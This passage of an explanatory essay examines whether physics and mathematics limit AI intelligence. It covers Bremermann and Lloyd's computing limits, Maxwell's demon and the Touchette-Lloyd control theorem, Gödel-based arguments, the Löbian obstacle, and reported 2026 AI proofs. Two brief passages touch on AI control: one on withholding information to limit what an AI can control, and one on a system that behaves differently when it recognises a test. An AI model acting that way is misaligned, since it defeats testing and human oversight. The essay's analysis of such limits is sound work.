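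Lloyd warns that nobody may ever reach these limits. The laptop's memory would be a plasma at about a billion degrees, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion. The laptop would have to make fewer than one error in 10¹⁰ operations to avoid overheating. Even at that error rate, correcting the errors would require 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the sun's total output, to pass through a machine the size of a carton of milk.

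He also gives a figure for ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and took part in 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total would be 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Getting data in and out would still be a serious practical problem. Reading 10²³ bits one after another, at a trillion bits a second, would take thousands of years. Energy would be another. By Landauer's bound, a machine that erased one bit per operation at this speed would need more than a hundred times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

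### Many operations in a few distinguishable states

The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits how often a system can reach a state completely distinguishable from its previous one. Lloyd and many others treated this as a limit on computing speed, which assumes that each operation takes the system to such a state. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) showed that this assumption can fail.

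Jordan's design attaches a clock to a quantum computer to record how many operations it has completed. The clock starts in a broad wave that covers many readings at once, and the wave moves forward through the calculation. It overlaps heavily with its earlier positions, much as a kilometre-long train passes a hundred posts, ten metres apart, while advancing only its own length. Jordan adds operations that do nothing at the beginning, so that the clock doesn't start with part of the work already done, and more at the end to give the wave room to finish. The whole calculation then passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, however many operations it contains. The timing of each operation is very uncertain, but the uncertainties are correlated, so the operations still happen in the right order.

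Jordan concluded that energy alone does not limit computing speed, and *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, accepts this. In his most efficient version, however, a longer calculation needs less energy but runs no faster. Increasing the computer's speed without limit on a fixed amount of energy would require strengthening the forces between its parts without limit. He leaves open whether a better design could avoid this, and whether the method would work despite noise and imperfect components.

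Jordan thinks unlimited speed is unlikely, because other physical limits would probably apply. If a computer stores one bit per atom and the atoms are 0.3 nanometres apart, light takes 10⁻¹⁸ seconds to travel between neighbours, so an operation on two neighbouring bits must take at least that long. Lloyd's total of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ is less certain than a theorem, because it rests on an assumption that Jordan has shown need not hold. But if the true limit is higher, it is even less of an obstacle to AI.

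### Go, Claude and the human brain

Go shows how little Bremermann's limit restricts a machine that doesn't search exhaustively. The board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, and about 10¹⁷⁰ of the possible arrangements are legal. An Earth-sized computer running for ten billion years can process at most 10⁹³ bits, so spending just one bit on each legal position would take 10⁷⁷ such computers.

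Nevertheless, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, and the best programs are now stronger than any human. After playing itself for less than three days, a 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed the version that had beaten Lee. Its first full training run used 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulated continuations for each move. Even at 300 moves a game, that is only about 2 × 10¹² continuations. Like AlphaZero, the program used a neural network to pick out promising moves, which is a heuristic in Bremermann's sense. His limit rules out solving Go by listing every position, but people can't do that either, so a program can beat them without it.

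Training a large language model also takes far less computation than the physical limits allow. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the largest may have taken more. Lloyd's laptop would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 2 × 10⁻²⁵ seconds. Anthropic's figure counts arithmetic on whole numbers or fractions, while Lloyd's counts changes to single bits. But even if each arithmetic operation took 10,000 of Lloyd's, the laptop would finish in about 2 × 10⁻²¹ seconds, and his computer made of ordinary matter would need about a tenth of a nanosecond.

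The limits do rule out some tasks for any machine, however intelligent. A 512-bit encryption key has about 10¹⁵⁴ possible values. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit and using one bit of processing per key, would need more than 10⁷¹ years to test them all. A codebreaker would have to steal the key or find a weakness in the cipher, and if breaking the cipher is truly intractable, there may be no usable shortcut.

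In *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, Raye includes the speed of light, the Margolus–Levitin theorem and the Bekenstein bound among the limits that no superintelligence could escape. He concludes that these limits rule out omniscience, but that better use of the computers already on Earth could still produce an enormous amount of knowledge. He also suggests that human brains are converging on physical limits. This is not true of the limits on speed, because most biological information processing is much slower than the Margolus–Levitin theorem allows, as *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* notes.

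Even if the brain performed 7 × 10²¹ operations a second, the maximum under Landauer's bound, Lloyd's computer made of ordinary matter would be about 10¹⁸ times faster, and his laptop nearly 10²⁹ times faster. These ratios compare only numbers of operations, and nobody knows how much more intelligent a given increase in speed would make a machine.

The speed of light leaves less room for improvement, but still a great deal. The fastest nerve signals travel at roughly 100 metres a second, so they take about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a computer that wide could send a signal from one end to the other in the same time as a brain.

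## Maxwell's demon and the information an agent needs to control anything

Fast computation alone doesn't give an agent control over anything. To bring about a particular outcome, an agent usually has to observe its surroundings and choose its action based on what it finds. A theorem from 2000 limits how much control an agent can gain from a given amount of observation. The limit applies to every goal-directed AI, as well as to people, animals and thermostats. The idea behind it goes back to Maxwell's demon, a nineteenth-century puzzle about whether a sufficiently observant being could build a perpetual motion machine.

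### The demon and its memory

In *Theory of Heat* (1871), the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a box of gas divided by a wall with a tiny door in it. A being small enough to see single molecules, later known as Maxwell's demon, works the door. It lets fast molecules pass from left to right and slow ones from right to left. The right side gets hotter and the left side colder, although the demon does no work on the gas. An engine could run on the temperature difference until both sides were at the same temperature, and then the demon could sort the gas again. Together, the demon and the engine would turn heat from their surroundings into work, as a perpetual motion machine of the second kind is supposed to do.

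In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a single molecule. Sagawa and Ueda (2007), in *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control*, describe a version of his engine that works as follows:

1. A molecule moves about in a box whose surroundings have a temperature *T*.
2. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box and looks to see which half the molecule is in. Both halves are equally likely, so it learns one bit.
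3. If the molecule is in the right half, the demon moves that half over to the left. If it is in the left half, the demon does nothing.
4. The molecule pushes the partition outwards like a piston until the box is back to its full size. It draws heat from the surroundings as it does so, and the piston can lift a small weight.

A single molecule in a volume *V* exerts an average pressure of *kT*/*V*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Adding up the pressure times the change in volume, from half the box to the whole box, gives the work:

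*W* = *kT* ln(*V* ÷ ½*V*) = *kT* ln 2

The box is back in its original state, but the demon's memory still holds a record of "left" or "right". A demon with a finite memory eventually has to clear it, and by Landauer's principle clearing one bit takes at least *kT* ln 2 of work, so the demon gains no net work.

Sagawa and Ueda turned this into a general law. For a system at a constant temperature, the work that a demon can extract by observing and then acting is limited by

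*W* ≤ −Δ*F* + (*kT* ln 2) × *I*

Here Δ*F* is the change in the system's free energy, the part of its energy that it could give up as work without the demon's information, and *I* is the number of bits the demon has learned about the system. Szilard's engine returns to its initial state, so Δ*F* is zero and one bit yields at most *kT* ln 2 of work. A demon that mistakes the side one time in ten is left with 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it learns only 0.53 bits and its average yield is at most 0.53 times as large.

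Sagawa and Ueda also worked out the limit for an engine that runs between two temperatures. With a boiler at 500 kelvin and surroundings at 300, Carnot's limit is 40 per cent of the heat drawn from the boiler. Each bit of information gained by observation allows up to *k* × 300 × ln 2 joules of work beyond that. Erasing the bit from a memory at 300 kelvin takes at least as much work, so there is no net gain. They assume, among other things, that the demon's action is perfectly reversible. *Universal validity of the second law of information thermodynamics* (2023) derives limits for measurement and feedback in general, without these assumptions.

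The energy involved is as tiny as the energy needed to erase a bit. Observation is far more useful to an agent for choosing what to do than for extracting energy.

### One bit of control for one bit of observation

In 2000 Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, asked how far any controller can reduce the uncertainty about a system's state. (Lloyd is the physicist who also described the one-kilogram "ultimate laptop".) They proved that

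Δ*H*(with feedback) ≤ Δ*H*(blind) + *I*(*X*;*C*)

The left side is the entropy that the controller removes from the system. Δ*H*(blind) is the most entropy that any one of its actions could remove without observing the system. *I*(*X*;*C*) is the mutual information between the system's initial state, *X*, and the controller's state, *C*, which determines its action. Each bit of information that the controller gains by observing the system therefore lets it remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

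Suppose a round turntable has eight compartments, one of which holds a coin, and the controller wants the coin at the front. All eight positions are equally likely, so the entropy is three bits. The controller can only turn the table. This *permutes* the positions, meaning it rearranges them without merging any, so turning the table blindly removes no entropy. The controller then learns one bit, whether the coin is in the front four positions or the back four, and turns the table halfway round if it is at the back. The coin is now in the front four, but two bits of uncertainty remain, and no other choice of turns could leave less. The chance of getting the coin exactly to the front has risen from 1/8 to 1/4. A second bit would raise it to 1/2, and a third would make success certain.

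Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, prove the theorem by treating a controller that observes as one that acts blindly on fewer possibilities. Observation reduces the average uncertainty about the system from *H*(*X*) to *H*(*X*|*C*), a difference of *I*(*X*;*C*). The chosen action then removes at most Δ*H*(blind), so the total reduction is at most Δ*H*(blind) + *I*(*X*;*C*). They point out that this argument uses no physical principle, so it holds whatever the controller is made of.

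Many useful actions need no observation. If the turntable's floor sloped so that the coin slid to the middle, the controller could remove all three bits without looking. Such an action merges many initial states into one, and by Landauer's principle the surroundings must absorb the lost entropy.

The blind term has to be the best result from any starting distribution, because an observation can make the same action more effective. For example, a marble is equally likely to be in any of four slots, and a controller can pull one of two levers. The red lever sends a marble from slot 1 or 2 to slot 1 and leaves the other slots alone. The blue lever sends a marble from slot 3 or 4 to slot 1, but also moves a marble from slot 1 to slot 3 or from slot 2 to slot 4. Pulling either lever blindly removes half a bit of the original two bits of uncertainty. If the controller first learns whether the marble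 is in slots 1–2 or slots 3–4, it can choose the lever that sends it to slot 1, so one bit of observation lets it remove both bits. This is consistent with the theorem because either lever, pulled blindly, removes a full bit when the marble is equally likely to start in either of the two slots that the lever merges. The blind term is therefore one bit, and the observation adds the other.

Low entropy is necessary for control but not sufficient. A controller that always turned the coin to the back of the table would leave no uncertainty and still fail. But some goals, such as shuffling a pack of cards, involve raising entropy, which takes no observation.

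The theorem also sets only a maximum, and a badly designed controller can fall far short of it. In a heating system, for example, the sensor's errors might be as large, on average, as the temperature fluctuations the system is supposed to correct. If both follow the usual bell curve, each reading supplies half a bit of information. A controller that corrects for the whole of each reading replaces the original fluctuations with the sensor's errors and gains nothing. Touchette and Lloyd's analysis shows that, with the same sensor and heater, it should correct for only half of each reading. That halves the variance (the average squared deviation from the target), which is the most that half a bit allows.

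An agent also needs enough different responses to make use of its information. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby called this requirement the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Suppose that no single response can make two different disturbances end in the same outcome. Then a controller that faces *D* possible disturbances with *R* possible responses cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below *D*/*R*. If the turntable can only stay still or turn halfway, the controller has two responses for eight positions, even if it sees exactly where the coin is. At least four final positions remain possible, which is again two bits of uncertainty. In such cases Ashby's law agrees with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, because a choice between *R* responses can reflect at most log₂ *R* bits of observation.

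The theorem covers one round of observation and action. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions related results for repeated feedback and for controlling the number of molecules inside living cells. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) explains that adding up the bits from each round doesn't give a limit that holds for every strategy, because a controller can also use what it remembers from earlier rounds. Touchette and Lloyd deal with this by counting only what each new observation adds to the controller's history. If the system is chaotic, the controller needs a steady supply of new observations just to stop its uncertainty about the system from growing.

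### Lawrence's argument from the demon

Neil Lawrence also starts from the demon when he compares superintelligence with perpetual motion. In *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*, he reasons that the second law can hold only if the demon's decisions are connected with thermodynamic entropy. He hopes this connection will lead to an equivalent of the second law for intelligence.

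Lawrence (2026) makes the argument most explicitly, in a Cambridge talk titled *Information, Energy and Intelligence*. An intelligent system has to acquire, store, process, erase and act on information, and he says that each of these uses energy. He then argues that superintelligence would violate fundamental physical law because nothing can learn infinitely fast, have unlimited memory, compute without using energy or be perfectly efficient.

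All four statements are true, but they rule out an unlimited machine, and a superintelligence only has to be clearly better than the best humans. The limit on learning comes from a theorem in statistics, the Cramér–Rao bound. For example, someone who tosses a nearly fair coin 100 times to estimate how often it lands heads will typically be wrong by about five percentage points, and no unbiased method does better. With 10,000 tosses, the typical error falls to half a point. The same bound applies to people, but a machine that studies 10,000 cases while a person studies 100 can be ten times as precise without violating it.

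The energy limit also leaves a lot of room for computation more efficient than the brain's. By Lawrence's own figures, the brain uses about six million times as much energy as Landauer's bound requires for its computation.

### The inaccessible game

Lawrence is looking for a stronger result in a mathematical model. Lawrence (2025), in *The Inaccessible Game*, describes a collection of variables that no outside observer can learn anything about. Each variable has a *marginal entropy*, its entropy considered on its own, and he assumes that the marginal entropies always add up to the same total:

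*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ = *C*

For example, two coins that are each equally likely to show heads or tails have a marginal entropy of one bit each, so the total, *C*, is two bits. If a mechanism makes the coins always match, the pair has only two possible states, and its joint entropy, *H*, is one bit. The other bit is the *multi-information*, *I*, which measures how strongly the variables depend on each other. If the mechanism breaks and the coins become independent, *H* rises to two bits and *I* falls to zero. In both cases *I* + *H* = *C*.

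Lawrence compares *I* to potential energy and *H* to kinetic energy. The variables start strongly correlated and then follow the path along which joint entropy rises fastest, as a gas that starts in one corner spreads through a room. In very large systems, and under some further conditions, the conserved total behaves like energy, and he derives Landauer's principle from it.

Ideally the game would start with a joint entropy of zero, but in ordinary probability this would make the marginal entropies zero too. If there is no uncertainty about a pair of coins, there is none about either coin. Lawrence (2026), in *The Origin of the Inaccessible Game*, avoids this by using quantum mechanics, in which two entangled particles can have a completely definite joint state although each particle on its own is completely random.

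No theorem in these papers covers superintelligence. The 2025 paper never mentions it, and the four main contributions Lawrence lists in the 2026 paper are about the game's starting state and how the game develops from there. The equations describe entropies and correlations. They have no term for a goal, a task or a level of performance, so they give no limit to compare with what the best humans can do. The conservation rule is also a postulate, whereas Joule could measure the heat that his falling weights produced. Lawrence acknowledges other gaps. For example, he has not proved that the variables must follow the type of probability distribution he uses.

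The game is also a strange model for an agent. No information passes in or out, so it has no mutual information with anything outside. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem implies that it could not use feedback to control anything there.

Lawrence doesn't claim to have finished the argument. *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) discusses Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that predicts everything from the laws of nature, complete data and unlimited calculation. Lawrence asks whether proving any of these three irreducible would make such intelligences impossible, and answers "I don't know". In *Information and Intelligence*, a talk from October 2026, he still only asks whether superintelligence and perpetual motion are impossible for the same reason. He tells his audience that if the conservation rule is flawed, everything he has built on it collapses.

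### Steering with and without sensors

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem has a proof that covers every controller, which Lawrence's conservation rule still lacks. It shows that an agent can't reliably control a system if it can neither observe the system nor find an action that works in every case. Suppose a lock's code was picked at random from about a trillion (2⁴⁰) possibilities. An AI with a single try and no information about the code has about one chance in a trillion of entering it correctly, and one bit of information only doubles that chance. Greater intelligence doesn't improve the odds. To get in reliably, the AI would have to watch someone enter the code, find a flaw in the lock, or break down the door.

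Keeping information from an AI therefore restricts what it can control. The restriction is weaker for actions that work without detailed information. A bulldozer, for example, can flatten a house whatever is inside it. Knowledge from earlier training also weakens the restriction, because an agent that already knows where coins usually end up has less uncertainty to remove.

An agent with ordinary sensors has far more information than most tasks require. To know a car's position across a three-metre lane to the nearest ten centimetres, a controller has to distinguish about 30 positions, which takes about five bits. At ten measurements a second, it needs 50 bits a second. A compressed video stream can supply five million. Even if only one bit in 10,000 concerned the car's position, the camera would supply ten times what the controller needed. By Landauer's principle, the minimum power needed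 to erase the whole stream from memory as it arrives is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ watts at room temperature.

The range of possible actions needn't limit a machine either. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so someone who types 100 words a minute produces about ten bits a second. A broadband connection can carry 100 million bits a second. This difference doesn't measure how much better the machine would be at anything, because ten well-chosen bits may achieve more than a million poorly chosen ones. But an AI could control far more than any person does without violating Ashby's law or Touchette and Lloyd's theorem.

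## Undecidable problems and the mathematics AI has since proved

Mathematics limits what computers can do, whatever their energy, speed or sensors. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing proved that no general method can answer every question of certain kinds, however long a computer runs. Philosophers have used these theorems to argue that no machine can match a human mathematician. A more recent argument makes the weaker claim that open problems in mathematics will stay hard for computers, but in 2026 AI systems began to solve such problems in large numbers.

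### The halting problem and Gödel's theorem

Some computer programs eventually halt and others run forever. In 1936, Turing asked whether a single program could tell, from the text of any program and its input, whether that program would halt. If such a program, *H*, existed, we could write another program, *D*, that reads a program's text and uses *H* to predict whether that program would halt when given its own text as input. *D* then does the opposite, running forever if *H* predicts halting and halting if *H* predicts running forever. If we give *D* its own text, *H* is wrong whichever answer it gives, so *H* cannot exist. The same argument defeats any fixed method of predicting 0s and 1s, as in the discussion of inductive bias.

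Turing's theorem is a worst-case result. It only rules out a method that correctly determines, for every program, whether that program will halt. Some cases are still easy, such as a program that prints one word and stops.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, concerns *formal systems*, which consist of axioms and rules of inference so precise that a computer can check any proof. If a system is consistent (it never proves a contradiction) and can express basic arithmetic, there are arithmetical statements it can neither prove nor disprove. A slightly weaker version follows from Turing's result. Suppose a system proved only true statements and could settle every statement of the form "program *p* halts". A computer could list all possible proofs, shortest first, until it reached a proof that *p* halts or a proof that it doesn't. That would solve the halting problem, so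 the system must leave some of these statements unsettled. Gödel's second theorem adds that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

These limits apply to anyone who works from the axioms. The continuum hypothesis, for example, states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that no one can prove or refute it from the standard axioms of set theory, if those axioms are consistent. That includes a superintelligence, although it could propose new axioms, as people have.

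### Lucas and Penrose

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows minds to be different from machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994. Its main steps are:

1. If a machine could match a human mathematician, some formal system *F* would prove exactly the statements that the mathematician can prove.
2. The mathematician's reasoning is consistent, so *F* is consistent.
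3. Gödel's method produces a statement, *G*, which amounts to "*F* cannot prove this statement". If *F* is consistent, it cannot prove *G*, so *G* is true.
4. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that *G* is true.
5. The mathematician can therefore prove something that *F* cannot, which contradicts step 1.

The mistake is in step 4. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *G* is true *if F is consistent*, and *F* can prove that conditional statement too. To drop the "if", the mathematician would have to prove that *F* is consistent. But *F* is supposed to contain everything the mathematician can prove, so this would mean proving that all their own mathematical reasoning is consistent. Nobody knows how to do that, and people have sometimes been wrongly confident that their reasoning was consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic,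 and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that it contained a contradiction.

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in 1962 with a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true and Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but that does not make him less intelligent than they are.

The argument also treats a machine as a system that never makes mistakes. Turing had pointed out in a 1947 lecture that the theorems don't limit how much intelligence might be shown by a machine that doesn't claim to be infallible. A language model guesses, makes errors and corrects some of them, much as mathematicians do, so its output is not the list of theorems of a consistent system.

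Penrose concluded that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate, and suggested that these were quantum effects inside nerve cells. Few neuroscientists or physicists accept this. If he were right, the limit on computers would not apply to brains, but engineers might build a device that used the same processes. A machine that could do everything except recognise the truth of its own Gödel statement could still outperform people at practically all of mathematics.

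### Proving that a successor is trustworthy

An AI that redesigned itself would face a related problem if it took only actions it had first proved safe in a formal system *F*. To build a faster successor that follows the same rule, it would need a general guarantee that any action *F* proves safe really is safe, because it can't examine all the successor's actions in advance.

A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out this guarantee. If *F* can prove "if *F* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *F* can already prove *P*. An agent that proved the guarantee for every action could therefore prove that every action was safe, including disastrous ones, and its proofs would be worthless. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. The agent could give its successor a weaker system that *F* can prove reliable, but each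 successor would have to do the same, and after enough generations the system would be too weak to be useful.

The obstacle applies only to an agent that needs proof, and developers usually rely on tests. When DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero, it replaced the neural network with a new version only if the new one won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against the best so far. The program became stronger than any human player without any proofs about its successors. If a new system passes 3,000 independent test cases without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than one in a thousand cases of the same kind. This is weaker than a proof and gives little assurance about unfamiliar situations or about a system that behaves differently when it recognises a test. These gaps are a serious problem for safety, but they don't stop capabilities from improving.

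Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, reaches a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines relative to a family of tasks, the probability of each task, a way to score performance, and a budget of resources such as computing time and memory. Majumdar argues that no program can correctly determine, for every agent, whether the agent meets this definition from its description, and that no agent can therefore certify itself or its successors as AGI. Majumdar calls any plan for recursive self-improvement that depends on such certification "ill-posed".

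The proof uses Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result from halting to other kinds of behaviour. One can alter an agent that meets the definition so that it first runs an unrelated program, *q*. The altered agent starts work only if *q* halts, so a certifier that could tell whether it still met the definition would solve the halting problem for *q*.

This proof has a gap because Majumdar's agents must keep to a fixed budget. A computer can always find out whether *q* halts within a billion steps by running it for that many steps. Majumdar doesn't explain why Rice's theorem, which concerns programs that may run forever, applies to agents with a fixed budget. The practical point is still sound, since nobody could test an agent on every task it might meet.

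Even if the proof were complete, it would rule out only a certifier that is right about every possible agent, whereas a developer has to assess just one. Majumdar accepts that an agent can improve on the tasks it is tested on, and notes that people don't meet any formal standard of generality either. People learn without a certificate of generality, and a machine could too.

The paper's warning about changes in the mix of tasks is more useful. Suppose an agent fails 0.5 per cent of its tasks and the standard allows 1 per cent. If 1 per cent of its work shifts to tasks it always fails, its failure rate rises to about 1.5 per cent and it no longer meets the standard. Developers therefore have to keep testing as a system's work changes.

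### Dean and Naibo's argument about open problems

Two philosophers, Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artifical Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, make a more practical argument from undecidability. They don't think people have an advantage over machines. They argue that settling open questions will remain difficult for computers for essentially the same reason that it is difficult for people. In simplified form, their premises are:

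1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and the right measure of its difficulty is the computational complexity of a general problem, which is to decide whether any given statement follows from the axioms.
2. This general problem has very high complexity.
3. If a problem has very high complexity, no computer that people can build and use will be able to decide arbitrary cases of it.

They conclude that AI will not substantially reduce the difficulty of finding proofs.

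The second premise is well established. With the usual axioms of mathematics, the general problem of whether a statement has a proof is undecidable. A computer can list proofs one after another and will eventually reach a proof of any provable statement, but if a statement has no proof, the search may never end.

Nor does a problem have to be undecidable to be hopeless in practice. Presburger arithmetic deals with whole numbers and addition but leaves out multiplication, and in 1930 Mojżesz Presburger found a method that decides every statement in it. In 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that any such method needs more than

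2^(2^(*cn*))

steps for some statements of *n* symbols, once *n* is large enough, where *c* is a fixed positive number. If *c* were 0.1 and the bound already held at 100 symbols, some statement of that length would take more than 10³⁰⁸ steps, far more than Bremermann's Earth-sized computer could carry out in ten billion years.

The first premise is the weak point, because mathematicians don't choose their questions at random from all possible statements. Dean and Naibo take this objection seriously, and give the example of testing whether a number is prime, for which there has long been an especially easy method when the number is one less than a power of 2. The questions that interest mathematicians might similarly be easier than the general problem, or they might be harder. Dean and Naibo know of no systematic theory that explains which is the case.

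### Were the early successes brute force?

They therefore examine three problems that computers had helped to solve. They argue that the successes all came from *brute-force search*, in which a program generates candidates and tests them, and that the results all had a simple logical form called Σ₁. A Σ₁ statement is a claim that some number or other finite object has a property that a computer can check. If the claim is true, a long enough search will find such an object and so prove it.

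One of the three was the Robbins problem, a question from the 1930s about the axioms of algebra. A mathematician reduced it to finding two expressions with a certain property, and a program found them in 1996. The successful run took eight days, and the final derivation was only 13 lines long.

Another concerned whole numbers for which *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham had asked whether, for a large enough *n*, every way of colouring the numbers from 1 to *n* in two colours must leave some such triple all one colour. In 2016 a program found a colouring that avoids this for the numbers up to 7,824, and proved that none exists for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof was more than 200 terabytes long.

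The most recent case involved FunSearch, a system that Google DeepMind built around a language model. The problem was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions in each dimension, with no three of the chosen points forming an evenly spaced sequence. The language model wrote short programs for choosing points, and the system kept the best ones and prompted the model to improve them. After about 2.5 million rounds, it had found a set of 512 points, 16 more than the previous record of 496.

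FunSearch relied on heuristics, as Bremermann had recommended, so "brute force" is a misleading name for its method. The grid has about 10¹⁹⁷⁵ possible sets of points, far too many to search exhaustively in 2.5 million rounds. Dean and Naibo acknowledge that the programs searched only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, and leave open whether there is a reason for their success or it was luck.

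Dean and Naibo's case rests more on the contrast with famous open problems. They point out that mathematicians have usually solved such problems by analogy, by borrowing ideas from distant fields or by inventing new theories, and that many of the problems, including the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP, are not Σ₁ statements. They wrote that it would be highly relevant if computers had already settled a famous problem or seemed about to, but they knew of no such case and thought that one, if it ever came, might be a long way off.

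### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, sets a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed.

In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias found an elementary statement that is true if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is. Let σ(*n*) be the sum of the divisors of *n*, and let *Hₙ* be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. Then for every whole number *n* from 1 upwards,

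σ(*n*) ≤ *Hₙ* + e^(*Hₙ*) ln *Hₙ*

The divisors of 12 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, which add up to 28, while the right-hand side is about 28.3. A computer can check one number after another, and a single failure would refute the hypothesis, but no amount of checking would prove that the inequality holds for all numbers. Logicians call a statement of this form Π₁. Because checking cases can't prove such a statement, Dean and Naibo described the hypothesis as beyond the direct reach of brute force.

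The proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long, probably more Lean code than humans have ever written. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), volunteers confirmed within a day that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checking programs accepted the proof. Two of those programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports running separate checks on all 175,187 files and finding no errors.

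Alpöge steered the work on the proof towards an analogy with a simpler problem, and Claude then worked out much of the argument, including parts outside Alpöge's expertise. The proof adapts a method that Sergei Stepanov had used on a related problem and combines it with ideas from another branch of number theory, so it doesn't look like brute force. Dean and Naibo had described analogy and borrowed ideas as typical of human solutions and missing from the computer's.

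People can't yet follow the proof, which is one way it does resemble the earlier computer proofs. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a version in ordinary mathematical language would run to 60,000 pages. But much of that length was unnecessary, because a version of 76,000 lines appeared within five days, and Rubinstein checked that too. Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page guide for human readers, though it still states thirteen steps of the argument without proof.

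### Four thousand problems

A single proof could be a special case, particularly when a mathematician chose the direction. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is better evidence of how far the method extends. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day because of a sign error. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on roughly 9 per cent of them.

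According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, around 45 per cent of papers came with Lean code. By the blog's estimate, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on a social network for mathematicians, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem in about 38 of 290 cases, which leaves some 250 in which it does. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who have many reservations about how people are using the technology, write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI "has become remarkably good at proving theorems".

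The amount of computing was modest. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a public OpenAI product. No computer could have found long proofs in that time by listing every possible text, because an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts of just 1,000 characters.

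Dean and Naibo could answer that a model that proposes and checks steps is still generating and testing. They note that "this statement has a proof" is always a Σ₁ claim, even if the statement itself is not, because a proof is a finite object that a computer can check. On that view, the Riemann hypothesis was within reach of a search if the program searched through proofs instead of numbers. But then a statement's class doesn't indicate whether AI can prove it. And if "brute force" means any process of trying ideas and discarding the ones that fail, it includes much of what human mathematicians do.

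They could also point to the roughly 3,600 problems on which OpenAI published nothing. Finding proofs is clearly still difficult, and the model may have solved the easiest problems on the list. But people had left the other 372 unsolved or incomplete too. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects the Riemann proof to mark the moment when AI overtook humans in mathematics. That is a lot to conclude from a proof that a mathematician helped to find, but the proof and OpenAI's results together make it very hard to maintain that AI won't make proofs substantially easier to find.

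None of this contradicts Gödel, Turing, or Fischer and Rabin. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary statement follows from the axioms, which has been known since 1936, and proving several hundred particular statements doesn't change that. But the evidence weakens the premise that this general problem measures the difficulty of the questions mathematicians ask. Many of those questions have turned out to be much easier than the worst case, just as a right angle is easy to trisect with ruler and compass even though no such method works for every angle.

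Some famous problems may be impossible to prove or refute from the standard axioms, in which case a superintelligence couldn't settle them from those axioms either. It also couldn't write a program that always reports correctly whether any given program will ever crash. Like careful programmers today, it would have to write software in restricted ways that make verification easier, and accept that it cannot tell whether some programs will crash.

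## The claimed proof that learning human-level intelligence is intractable

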